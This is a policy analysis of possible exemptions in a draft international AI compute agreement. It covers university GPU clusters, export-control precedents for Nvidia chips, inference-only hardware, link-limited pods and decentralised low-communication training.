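Many universities already own more than 16 H100-equivalents, the limit in the MIRI draft, so they would need an exemption much sooner than gamers would. Scher and colleagues give "every supercomputer" as an example of a covered chip cluster, but the limit also covers much smaller academic machines. Some university machines are large enough for training runs that the draft would ban, and Swiss researchers have already completed such a run. This weakens the argument universities could make that their chips serve science and need no monitoring.

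### How large academic systems are

Many academic systems use Nvidia's GH200, which joins a GPU like the H100 to an ordinary processor and counts as about one H100-equivalent. The H200 also counts as one. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives figures that imply the newer B200 counts as about 2.27. The times in the table assume 8-bit numbers and half of peak speed, as the draft does.

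| System | AI chips | H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory workstation | 4 RTX 5090s | 1.7 | 10 weeks | 19 years |
| One brain-research project, University of Virginia | 36 GH200s | 36 | 3 days | 11 months |
| VISION, Texas A&M University | 760 H200s | 760 | 4 hours | 15 days |
| HiPerGator, University of Florida | 504 B200s | 1,150 | 2 hours | 10 days |
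| Jean Zay, France | 1,456 H100s | 1,456 | 2 hours | 8 days |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 GH200s | 5,448 | 31 minutes | 2 days |
| Horizon, University of Texas | 4,000 Blackwell GPUs | 9,100 | 19 minutes | 31 hours |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752 GH200s | 10,752 | 16 minutes | 26 hours |
| JUPITER, Germany | about 24,000 GH200s | 24,000 | 7 minutes | 12 hours |

The biggest systems are national machines that researchers elsewhere use over the internet. JUPITER was the fastest supercomputer in Europe when it opened (insideHPC, *Ceremony Marks Launch of the Exascale Supercomputer JUPITER*, 2025), and Horizon admitted its first users in November 2026 (Yarbrough, *Horizon Opens to Early Users*, 2026). But universities also buy large systems for themselves. Texas A&M spent $45 million on VISION (Texas A&M University System, *Texas A&M System Home to Nation’s Fastest University Supercomputer*),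 and the University of Florida ordered its 504 B200s to upgrade a campus cluster (University of Florida, 2025). Even one professor's grant can buy more chips than the draft's limit allows, as it did for brain research at UVA (UVA Research News, *36 Grace Hopper Superchips Coming to UVA to Support Brain Data Research*, 2026).

A campus cluster of 300 H100s shows what such a machine could do:

300 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 2.97 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second

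10²² ÷ (2.97 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 33,700 seconds, or 9.4 hours

At the draft's assumed speed, 300 chips would take about 39 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Real projects are slower. *Apertus* (2025) reports that Swiss universities trained the language model Apertus on Alps with 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP in around 6 million GPU-hours, which is about a third of the assumed speed. At the Apertus rate, 300 chips would need 30 hours to reach 10²² FLOP and four months to reach 10²⁴, still well within the length of a research project.

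An exemption by size would cover few campus clusters. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) lists nine institutions that had between 38 and 490 GPUs each in 2024, many of them old. The University of Sydney's 108 V100s, a chip launched in 2017, have only about as much computing power as 14 H100s. But each has at least 16 gigabytes of memory, so together they have at least 1,728 gigabytes, which is over the draft's limit of 1,280. By the same calculation, at least eight of the nine institutions were over the limit. Only the University of Western Australia, with 38 GPUs of several kinds, might have been under it.

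The memory limit also applies to a cluster in Graz, Austria, that serves the digital humanities. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) lists 12 H200s and eight smaller cards there. Together they match about 14 H100s in arithmetic performance but have 2,268 gigabytes of memory. The drafters probably did not mean to restrict historians and linguists, but the same chips could run or adapt a large model for other users.

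### Can "research" define an exemption?

The simplest rule would exempt any cluster that a university or public research body owns. This would exempt Alps, although training Apertus there took almost seven times as much computing as the draft allows. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that further training of the larger version took about 1.5 million GPU-hours. At the original training's rate of computing per GPU-hour, that is about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 17 times the draft's limit for further training of an existing model.

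Who owns a machine is also a poor guide to who uses it. The University of Bristol runs Isambard-AI, but companies and start-ups can use it too, according to the university's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. Texas Tech University (2026) says its new Nvidia systems are built for "broad industry application" as well as for academia. Texas A&M Stories' *Texas A&M supercomputer named most powerful among US universities* (2026) lists national defence, drug discovery and farming among VISION's uses. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which works mainly for the US Defense Department, has 632 H100s, and *Scaling Performance of Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) notes that its computing centre supports users at several security levels. Exempting clusters by owner would encourage companies and armies to place their chips with universities.

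Drafters could define research by activity instead. Britain's public research funder, UKRI, does this when it allocates time on national AI computers. It accepts fundamental research, feasibility studies, industrial research and experimental development, but only research organisations may apply to do fundamental research. These categories help a funder decide who should get free computing, but they are less useful for judging risk, because the same model could come out of fundamental research or product development.

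The amount of computing doesn't separate harmless science from language models either. Lucie 7B, a French language model trained on Jean Zay, has about 7 billion parameters and learned from about 2.3 trillion fragments of text, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). By the usual approximation, its training took:

6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 2.3 × 10¹² ≈ 9.7 × 10²² FLOP

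*Samples, Sources, Space* (2026), a study of the fine structure of the human brain, used 9.4 × 10²² FLOP on JUPITER. That total covers models of several sizes, so each run used less, but some probably exceeded the draft's reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP.

An inspector with access to the code and data could easily tell brain images from text, so a run's purpose can help inspectors decide whether to approve it. But purpose is a poor reason to leave a whole machine unmonitored, because the next user may have a different purpose.

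### Two American rules that exempted by quantity

The United States has tried exempting computing by quantity, regardless of who owns it. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country. One exception let a buyer receive chips with a total TPP of up to 26.9 million, or about 1,700 H100s, each calendar year without a licence. Buyers in China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could not use it.

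Under the exception, the buyer had to certify that the purchase would not take it over the allowance, and the exporter had to send the certificate to the bureau within 30 days of the export. The exporter also had to sell directly to the buyer and report shipments above a TPP of 3.2 million, or about 200 H100s.

This allowance was 106 times the MIRI limit, but the two have a similar logic. According to CSIS, the rule treated 10²⁶ FLOP as the frontier of AI training. At the speed the MIRI draft assumes, 1,700 H100s would take almost two years to do that much computation. The 16 H100s allowed by the draft would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, its threshold for a ban. The exemptions differ in size mainly because they are based on different estimates of how much training compute is dangerous.

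A yearly allowance also limits purchases, not holdings, so a university could have bought 5,100 H100s in three years. A machine like Alps would have taken more than six years of allowances. As CSIS points out, the allowance covered fewer chips as they got faster, falling from about 742 B200s to 448 of the later GB300s.

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. Export controls went back to depending on the chip and its destination. The January 2026 policy on sales to China limits quantity but sets no allowance for individual buyers.

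President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, had a much higher threshold and required only reporting. It covered any cluster in a single data centre with connections faster than 100 gigabits a second and a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second for AI training. The order did not specify how many bits the numbers in those operations should have, so the threshold is about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits but half that at 8 bits. Yarbrough gives Horizon's speed as 20 × 10¹⁸ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 80 × 10¹⁸ on 4-bit numbers, which is either a fifth or four-fifths of the threshold. A threshold in TPP would avoid this problem.

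No system in the table above reaches the order's threshold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argued that governments would probably need a lower threshold to track computing effectively. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the order he signed three days later set no threshold for clusters. California's 2025 law on frontier AI instead sets a threshold for training runs, covering developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about 15 times as much as Apertus took.

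### A higher limit for universities

An AI agreement could raise the size limit for academic clusters. A limit of 300 H100-equivalents would exempt most of the Australian clusters, but a single cluster of that size could complete a banned run in 39 days to four months. It would be safer to keep small academic clusters on the register, with occasional inspections instead of inspectors stationed on site. START I similarly excluded training launchers from its main limit but still covered them under the treaty.

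Negotiators might also copy START I by giving each country a capped allowance for research. START I's allowances were fairly safe because they were small compared with each side's forces. That reasoning fails for AI chips because, as Scher and colleagues point out, the number of unmonitored chips matters, not their share of the total. One per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips would be about 200,000. If each matched an H100, together they could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under an hour and a half.

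### Approving projects one at a time

Researchers who use national machines already have to apply for time. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) identified 87 German academic clusters, 12 of which require outside users to submit a proposal for peer review. Isambard-AI's smallest application route offers 10,000 GPU-hours and its largest offers 1.4 million, according to Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*. At the rate Apertus achieved, 10²² FLOP takes about 8,900 GPU-hours and 10²⁴ takes about 890,000. The smallest route is therefore enough to pass the draft's reporting threshold, and the largest is enough to break its ban.

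The organisations that review these applications could also check for dangerous training. That would add little paperwork for users of national machines, but much more for people who now simply log in to their own department's cluster.

Academics would have good reason to complain about the delay. UKRI's 2026 call for Isambard-AI's largest grants closed on 17 July, and projects could start on 24 August at the earliest. In another UKRI call, the wait was four to eight weeks. The draft would add a second review, since American and Chinese inspectors must be on site to approve any run above 10²² FLOP. Jean Zay provides up to 12.75 million GPU-hours a year, enough for about 1,400 runs of that size at Apertus's rate, or four a day. Most of its users would train smaller models or none, but a few busy centres could keep many inspectors occupied.

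The draft reduces the delay by letting its technical body approve a set of small changes in advance, so researchers do not have to ask again after each adjustment. Its carve-outs can also create a presumption of approval for fields such as medicine. But the draft sets no deadline for a decision, whereas under START I's conversion rules a converted bomber changed status after 20 days even if nobody had inspected it. Automatic approval would be riskier for AI, because a developer can copy a finished model, but negotiators could at least require inspectors to give reasons for a refusal within a fixed time.

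### Moving small clusters into shared centres

The remaining option is to move the chips and let their owners use them remotely. Scher and colleagues suggest that owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger monitored facility, while large data centres could stay where they are. They do not consider this overly onerous, since cloud customers already use chips remotely.

Many academics also use shared computers remotely. Earlier large systems at the Texas centre that runs Horizon have served more than 130,000 students and researchers, according to Yarbrough. Georgia Tech (2026) opened a supercomputer called Nexus, which offers both cloud-based and traditional services, to researchers across the United States in October 2026. Remote access suits most training and simulation, but it is less convenient for a laboratory that connects its chips to a robot or a microscope,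 or for a hospital that is not allowed to send patient records elsewhere.

Universities would also worry about the cost, especially if they had just paid for a machine room and now had to pay again to empty it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests tax incentives or help with infrastructure for institutions that move their chips into large data centres. Governments could also build shared computing cheap enough that universities would not need their own. Tax incentives would do little for public universities, which generally pay no income tax, so direct grants would probably work better.

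The draft's other duties would burden even centres that stay where they are. Operators would have to update their register of chips every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving a chip and wait for permission to throw away a broken one. The draft also asks countries to avoid housing AI chips with other computers, but scientific centres often combine the two. Horizon will get additional ordinary processors in early 2027. The authors acknowledge that separating them might not be worth the inconvenience.

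Universities buy their own chips partly to avoid queues. The University of Texas reserved more than 1,000 GPUs for its own staff and students, and UT News (2025) advertised frequent access for people who need hundreds of chips at once. Unless a shared centre guaranteed owners as many hours on their own chips as they have now, those with the largest clusters would be the most reluctant to join.

Neither shared centres nor an exemption for their hardware would satisfy academics who object to limits on what they may study. Above 10²² FLOP, the draft permits only training techniques on an approved list, although much of machine-learning researchers' work is inventing new ones. It also restricts some AI research regardless of how little computing it needs. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that better methods would otherwise make the limits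 on chips useless. They want the restrictions to be narrow, and estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research. Many of those people probably work at companies, but the academics among them would be barred from part of their field even if their universities kept every chip.

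## Could inference chips be exempted?

Universities want to train models, but most people and companies only run models that others have trained. If a chip could run models but not train them, an agreement might exempt it at little risk. Ordinary AI chips can do both, so manufacturers have to limit a chip's capabilities to make it unsuitable for training. Some have slowed the links between chips, and others have cut a chip's arithmetic speed while keeping its memory fast. A few start-ups have designed chips solely to run models.

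American export rules have already tried exempting slower links and reduced arithmetic, because Nvidia made chips of both sorts for China.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Links to other chips | Memory bandwidth | American rule for sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB a second | 2,039 GB a second | Licence needed since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB a second | 2,039 GB a second | Exempt until October 2023 |
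| H100 | 15,824 | 900 GB a second | 3,350 GB a second | Licence needed since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 GB a second | 3,350 GB a second | Exempt until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB a second | 4,000 GB a second | Exempt until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 900 GB a second | 4,800 GB a second | Licence needed, with case-by-case review since January 2026 |

### Why training needs more communication

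To train a large model quickly, developers give copies of it to many groups of chips. Each group works through different text and calculates how every parameter should change. The groups then average their results so that the copies stay the same. Each group has one result per parameter, so every exchange is about as large as the model itself. A group that only runs the model sends much less data, because it receives a question and returns an answer.

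Scher and Thiergart estimate the difference in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Meta trained this model mostly on groups of 128 H100s. Its 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the groups completed a round of training about every 6.2 seconds:

810 gigabytes ÷ 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 gigabytes a second in each direction

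When running the model, the same 128 chips could read roughly 40,000 fragments of text a second. The model knows 128,000 different fragments, so 17 bits are enough to identify each one:

40,000 × 17 ÷ 8 = 85,000 bytes a second

Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much communication between groups of chips as inference does. Within a group, the chips share one copy of the model and need fast links for both training and inference. A limit on links can separate the two only if it applies outside a group large enough to run the model.

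### The A800 and H800

The American rule of October 2022 set a limit of 600 gigabytes a second on each chip's data transfer rate, excluding transfers to and from memory, according to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). The A100 transferred data at exactly that rate, so a slight reduction was enough to take it outside the rule.

Nvidia cut the speed to 400 gigabytes a second, left the arithmetic performance unchanged and sold the result as the A800. The company said the chip met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it", according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. Nvidia modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800. Fortune (2023) described this as "a clever tweak" followed by a new name.

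The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how little the slower links mattered. It trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s in about two months, using 2.8 million GPU-hours. Its engineers reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication and limited how many servers each fragment of text could be sent to. They also did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers. The slower links meant extra work and some loss of speed, but the model was still near the state of the art months after its release.

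The Llama figures help explain this. An exchange of 131 gigabytes a second among groups of 128 chips is only about one gigabyte a second per chip. The H800 could transfer 400 gigabytes a second, although it needed much of that for traffic within a server.

The Commerce Department dropped the link test in October 2023 because it concluded that chips below its limits could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Nvidia had designed its chips for China around that test, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Dropping the test would have been enough to catch two of those chips, the A800 and H800, because both were already above the main limit on arithmetic. Officials said that a new threshold for performance density would catch them, Export Compliance Daily reported.

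The exemption lasted a year, but chips sold under it remained in use after it ended. DeepSeek released V3, which was trained on such chips, in December 2024, 14 months after the rule changed. An AI agreement would face the same problem if it ended an exemption after manufacturers had sold large numbers of exempt chips. It would need a rule for those chips as well as for new ones.

### Fixed sets and pods

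The Bureau of Industry and Security remained interested in limiting links. In the rule that removed the old test, it asked for hard-to-circumvent technical ways to exempt controlled chips. Its example was a product containing up to 256 AI chips. The chips would have fast links to one another, but the product could send or receive no more than one gigabyte a second to or from the outside. Each chip would identify itself to the others with a cryptographic signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Tamperproof hardware would protect the key.

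Kulp and colleagues (2024), at the research organisation RAND, developed this idea as a "fixed set" in response to the request. The manufacturer decides before sale which chips may communicate quickly with each other, and the chips block fast connections to any others. Somebody who buys a hundred sets therefore cannot easily join them into one large machine.

Other organisations suggested related designs. *FLI Response to BIS* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024) proposed hardware that needs remote approval once it detects that it is in a cluster above a certain size or link speed. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, would have reduced the number of ordinary chips that buyers in less trusted countries could get without a licence. These buyers could have exceeded the reduced limit, up to a total of about 1,700 H100s, only if the additional chips passed a security certification.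 Fixed sets were one possible feature for that certification.

Scher and Thiergart's version works with chips that people already own. They would arrange the chips in pods of 128. The links inside a pod would run at full speed, at least 400 gigabits a second. The pod's connection to everything else would carry one megabit a second, which is slower than an ordinary home internet line.

They set this limit by assuming that a cheat would use training methods that communicate less. If the groups exchanged results 100 times less often and compressed them 100-fold, they would need about 13.1 million bytes a second. A limit of one megabit a second would make even this training about 100 times slower, but still leave room for the 85,000 bytes of text. By the same estimate, the bureau's example of one gigabyte a second looks weak, because it is 76 times what the cheat would need.

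A cheat might instead split one model's layers across pods, which would pass intermediate results to each other. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a model designed for this could train on 12.5 fragments a second through the slow link. Hundredfold compression would raise that to 1,250 a second, still far below the 2.6 million at which Meta trained Llama.

The pods would be awkward to use:

- **Loading a model.** Llama 405B would take 75 days to enter a pod at one megabit a second, so the authors suggest a switch that opens a fast connection occasionally, perhaps every 48 hours. A cheat could also use these openings to exchange training results. Loading requires data to flow only inwards, so the switch could keep the outward link slow.
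- **Pictures and video.** A one-megabyte picture would take eight seconds to leave. A pod of 128 H100s, worth about $4 million in 2025, could therefore send out only seven or eight pictures a minute. The authors suggest keeping some pods for text and supervising others more closely.
- **Hidden radios.** A transmitter as fast as a 5G phone would be enough to defeat the limit, so each pod might need a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

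The size of the pod is a more serious problem for the MIRI draft. At the speed the draft assumes, 128 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months without exchanging any data with the outside world. Scher and Thiergart were trying to prevent training runs larger than that.

Smaller pods could solve this. The draft counts all chips in the same place as one cluster, however slow their links, so a data centre gains nothing by dividing its chips into pods. Negotiators could count each pod separately if it had no more than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for Llama 405B with 470 gigabytes to spare. They would run the model less efficiently than 128 chips, but each pod would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

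The limits would also have to be hard to undo. An owner could restore a pod's fast links by changing some networking equipment, much as the US Navy could in principle have reopened its converted missile tubes. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that this gives a country an easy way out of an agreement. A fixed set would be harder to undo because the manufacturer builds the limit into the chips, but it would not limit the millions of chips already in use.

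### The H20: slow arithmetic and fast memory

Nvidia had slowed the links on the A800 and H800 so that it could sell them in China. When it could no longer sell them there, it made the H20, which has links as fast as the H100's and faster memory, but only 15 per cent of its arithmetic performance. The H20's TPP of 2,368 was just under the limit of 2,400, and its performance density of 2.9 was under the limit of 3.2 for chips in its range. Nvidia could therefore sell it without a licence or advance notice.

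These changes hurt training much more than inference. To write one fragment of text, a chip has to read all the parameters it uses from memory, but it performs only about two FLOP for each. Reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes at one byte each, so the highest speeds for a single user are:

H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57 fragments a second

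H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48 fragments a second

The H20 is faster here, although its arithmetic is much slower. The H100 is faster when it serves many users at once or processes a long document, because it can then do more calculations each time it reads the parameters.

The H20 can still train models, and its fast links make it easy to combine with other H20s. Seven H20s together have slightly more arithmetic performance than one H100. A data centre with 100,000 of them could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 19 hours at half of peak speed. Reducing a chip's arithmetic performance raises the cost of training but doesn't prevent it, so an exemption for such chips would need a cap on the number of chips.

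The MIRI draft's computing limit would allow 106 H20s in an exempt cluster, but its memory limit would allow only 13. Fourteen H20s would need about 15 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the memory limit is very strict if training is the only concern. It makes more sense if running a powerful model is also dangerous.

### From the H20 to the H200

The H20's exemption lasted about 18 months. In April 2025 the American government told Nvidia that the chip needed a licence, citing the risk that China would use it in a supercomputer. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. The government changed course in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 per cent of the revenue from licensed sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the following quarter.

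In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. The January 2026 licensing policy put this into effect, with a TPP ceiling nearly nine times the H20's TPP. The H200 is as fast as an H100, so it is not an inference-only chip. The United States was now relying on quantity limits and checks on buyers, rather than on selling China chips that were bad at training.

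Case-by-case review depends heavily on the reviewers. The official in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The government also had a financial interest in the sales, because it collected a 25 per cent tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported.

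China also had its own restrictions. By July 2026 more Chinese companies had American licences, but deliveries were still negligible (Li 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. The US reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

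On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter ending 25 October. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, did not explain the decision, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan. If the chips cost about $30,000 each, Nvidia delivered around 80,000 that quarter, or 5,000 times the MIRI limit.

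The United States could change these rules alone whenever it disliked the result, but treaty parties would usually have to agree on a change. They would therefore need to choose a better test at the start.

### Chips that only run models

A chip designed for inference might be safer than a weakened general chip, but designers mean different things by "inference chip".

| Design | How it differs from a GPU | What it cannot do | Could it help with training? |
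|---|---|---|---|
| Groq's first LPU | 230 megabytes of very fast memory on the chip and none outside it | Hold more than a tiny part of a large model | In principle, with thousands of chips |
| Etched's Sohu | Circuits arranged for transformers | Run other kinds of model, such as older image recognisers | In principle, because training a transformer uses similar arithmetic |
| Taalas's HC1 | One model's parameters built into the circuits | Run a different model or change the built-in parameters | Only indirectly, or by training a small addition to the model |

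Groq's chip stores parameters beside the circuits that use them, which avoids slow reads from external memory. The software plans every operation in advance. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 300 of these chips at one byte per parameter. Training it at the usual 16 bytes per parameter would require nearly 4,900 chips for storage alone. Such training would be expensive and slow, but a government might be willing to pay for it. Nvidia evidently thought the design had a future, since it licensed Groq's technology in December 2025 and hired its founder.

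Total processing performance (TPP) would be a poor way to identify an inference chip like Groq's. Groq's chip has a TPP of about 6,000, higher than the A100's, although the A100 is far more useful for training.

In 2024 the Californian start-up Etched announced Sohu, a chip that runs only transformers. This restriction would rule out many harmless uses, such as older systems for recognising images or predicting the shapes of proteins. But most of the models that worry the drafters are transformers, so the restriction is poorly suited to an arms control agreement.

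Taalas, a company in Toronto, has gone furthest by building a model into the chip itself. Its HC1, announced in February 2026, contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, and can generate about 17,000 word fragments a second for one user. The model's parameters are part of the chip's metal, so a software update can't replace them. However, the chip also has some ordinary memory that can hold a small set of extra parameters to adjust the model's behaviour. Taalas says it can produce a chip for a new model in about two months by changing two of the metal layers.

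Scher and Thiergart doubt that an inference-only limit would hold against a capable state, and think that making it hold may be "extremely difficult or effectively impossible". They note that some inference chips lack operations needed for the backward pass of training, but a skilled engineer might approximate those operations or send them to a different chip. Engineers could also design new training methods to suit the exempt hardware.

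An inference chip that cannot run the backward step of training could still be used to adjust an existing model, so that limit alone does not make it safe to exempt. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi et al., 2023) describes a method that nudges the model's parameters slightly in one direction, runs the model, then nudges them the other way and runs it again. Comparing the two results shows which direction is better. The method needs about as little memory as inference, and it let a single 80-gigabyte A100 adjust a model with 30 billion parameters. However, it is inefficient, and the paper's results do not show that anyone could train a large model from scratch this way.

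A better test would be whether the owner can change the parameters. Groq's and Etched's chips let the owner load any parameters that fit. The HC1's owner can change only the small addition, and a laboratory could verify this by examining the circuits. The HC1 resembles a submarine with its missile section cut out, because the owner cannot add the missing capability.

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about using inference-only chips in domestic regulation, where companies have fewer resources than states and employees can report violations. They estimate that designing and testing a suitable chip would take at least two years, and mass production would take more time. Until then, nearly all chips running models would be general-purpose.

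### Is inference harmless?

All these designs assume that running a model is safe. That was more plausible when developers trained models almost entirely on text that people had written. They now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model uses inference to attempt many problems and then learns from the attempts that succeed.

Suppose a developer keeps one attempt in four. For each fragment that the developer keeps, the model has to write four, at two FLOP per parameter, and learn from one, at six:

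4 × 2 = 8 FLOP per parameter for writing

1 × 6 = 6 FLOP per parameter for learning

Writing would account for 57 per cent of the arithmetic. It would probably take a larger share of the time, because a chip's arithmetic circuits are often idle during writing while the chip reads from memory. A developer could do the writing on exempt chips and declare only the learning.

Slow links would hinder reinforcement learning, because the chips that generate the model's outputs need new parameters as the model improves, and sending Llama 405B to a pod would take 75 days. A developer could instead update only a small addition to the model and send that. An addition 1 per cent of the model's size would take about 18 hours to send, which is slow for reinforcement learning but not impossible.

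Slow links would do little to stop one model from generating text to train another. The model generating the text doesn't change, so it only has to be loaded once. Based on Scher and Thiergart's figures, a pod could generate about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) a second. Sixty pods could generate 15 trillion in a year, about as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1. Scher and Thiergart warn that their limits might no longer slow training much if it came to consist mainly of generating such text.

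Inference can also make a finished model more capable. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. It scored 87.5 per cent, without further training, when it used about 172 times as much computing power for reasoning. A limit on training therefore does not determine what a model can do, because its owner can get better answers by using more inference.

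AI agents create a further problem because running them can produce research that makes training more efficient. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose programs and keep improving the best ones. One of its programs made an important operation in training Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut their total training time by a modest 1 per cent. Scher and Thiergart worry that AI systems could similarly help a country find training methods that get around limits on links.

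Exempting inference chips would undermine the MIRI draft's ban on research into better training methods, because inspectors would not see AI agents using those chips to do that research.

An unmonitored cluster running 20 AI agents might be tolerable, but one running 100,000 would amount to a very large research institute. Sixteen H100s could generate about 1,000 tokens a second with Llama 405B, enough for 20 agents working continuously at 50 tokens a second each. At the same rate, 80,000 chips could run 100,000 agents. Llama 405B dates from 2024, and newer models often use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the same chips could probably run more agents.

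### What would an exemption preserve?

The best argument for exempting inference chips is that doing so would preserve most of AI's public benefits. Translation, programming help, customer service and medical advice require running a model, but not training a new one each time. Scher and Thiergart see inference-only chips as an excellent way to keep these benefits if the risks come from training. They also think investing in specialised chips is likely to be safer than investing in general-purpose ones.

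An agreement could preserve most of these benefits without an exemption, since the MIRI draft already lets people use existing models in monitored data centres. Exempting inference chips would mainly avoid the cost and intrusion of inspections. This would help most where keeping the chip in a data centre is impractical, such as in a car or a hospital that needs it to work when the internet connection fails. A single car or hospital would often be under the limit of 16 H100-equivalents anyway.

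Hard-wired chips, which have a model built into them, have the strongest claim to an exemption. Their main commercial weakness is that they go out of date when a better model appears, but an agreement that stopped the development of better models would remove much of this weakness. Inspectors could test a model before the factory built it into a chip, and checking the factory would be easier than checking thousands of customers. The agreement would still need to cap the number of chips carrying any model that could do useful AI research.

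For general chips, a pod of 16 H100s is a more promising candidate for exemption than an H20, since an owner can connect H20s into a cluster of any size. Negotiators would probably still want to register the pods and inspect them occasionally, because a company with 5,000 pods would own 80,000 H100s and could run 100,000 agents on them without connecting the pods to each other.

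## What happens when many exempt devices are pooled?

A single exempt cluster is safe mainly because it is slow. Under the MIRI draft, 16 undeclared H100s would need two years to reach the banned total of 10²⁴ FLOP. Eight such clusters training one model together could reach that total in about five months, even over ordinary internet connections.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) distinguishes two uses of this kind of training. Large companies can link their own data centres, and communities can train a model together over the internet. Only the second is directly relevant to exemptions, because a large company's data centres would already be far above any proposed limit.

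### How low-communication training works

In ordinary training, chips share their results after every batch of text, which can mean several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. The internet is far too slow for that. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works through the example of a model with 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek-V3, on connections that upload 60 megabits a second. Sending and receiving one update at 32 bits per parameter would take:

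2 × 671 × 10⁹ × 32 ÷ (60 × 10⁶) ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days

The model needed about 235,000 updates, so training would take roughly 5,000 years.

Low-communication training makes the exchanges both rarer and smaller. Many versions build on DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. A round goes like this:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the text for a fixed number of steps, without contacting the others.
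3. Each site compares its new parameters with the old ones to see how far each has moved.
4. The sites compress these differences and exchange them.
5. Every site applies the average difference to the old model, so that all the copies match again.

In symbols, the last step is:

new model = old model − α × average of (old model − each site's copy)

When α is 1, the new model is the average of the copies. In the DiLoCo experiments, the copies trained for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in quality.

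Compression can save even more. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe the largest model that anyone is known to have trained this way over the internet. From every block of 4,096 differences, a site sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position:

64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits

Sending all 4,096 values in the block at 32 bits each would have taken 131,072 bits, 146 times as many as the site sent. The site kept a record of what it had left out and added most of it to the next round, so small changes were delayed but seldom lost.

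### What pooling costs

The copies diverge between exchanges because each is trained on different text, and averaging several good models does not always produce a good one. Epoch AI estimates that training at eight sites instead of one has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

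Sites also run at different speeds, so a slow site's updates may be based on an outdated version of the shared model by the time they arrive. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google by mixing two generations of TPU. Merging each site's result as soon as it arrived gave the model an average score of 25.7 on image tests, compared with 37.6 when the system waited for every site. Waiting briefly for sites that were nearly ready brought the score back to 37.0 and left no chips idle. Outdated updates look like a manageable engineering problem, at least among eight sites run by one company.

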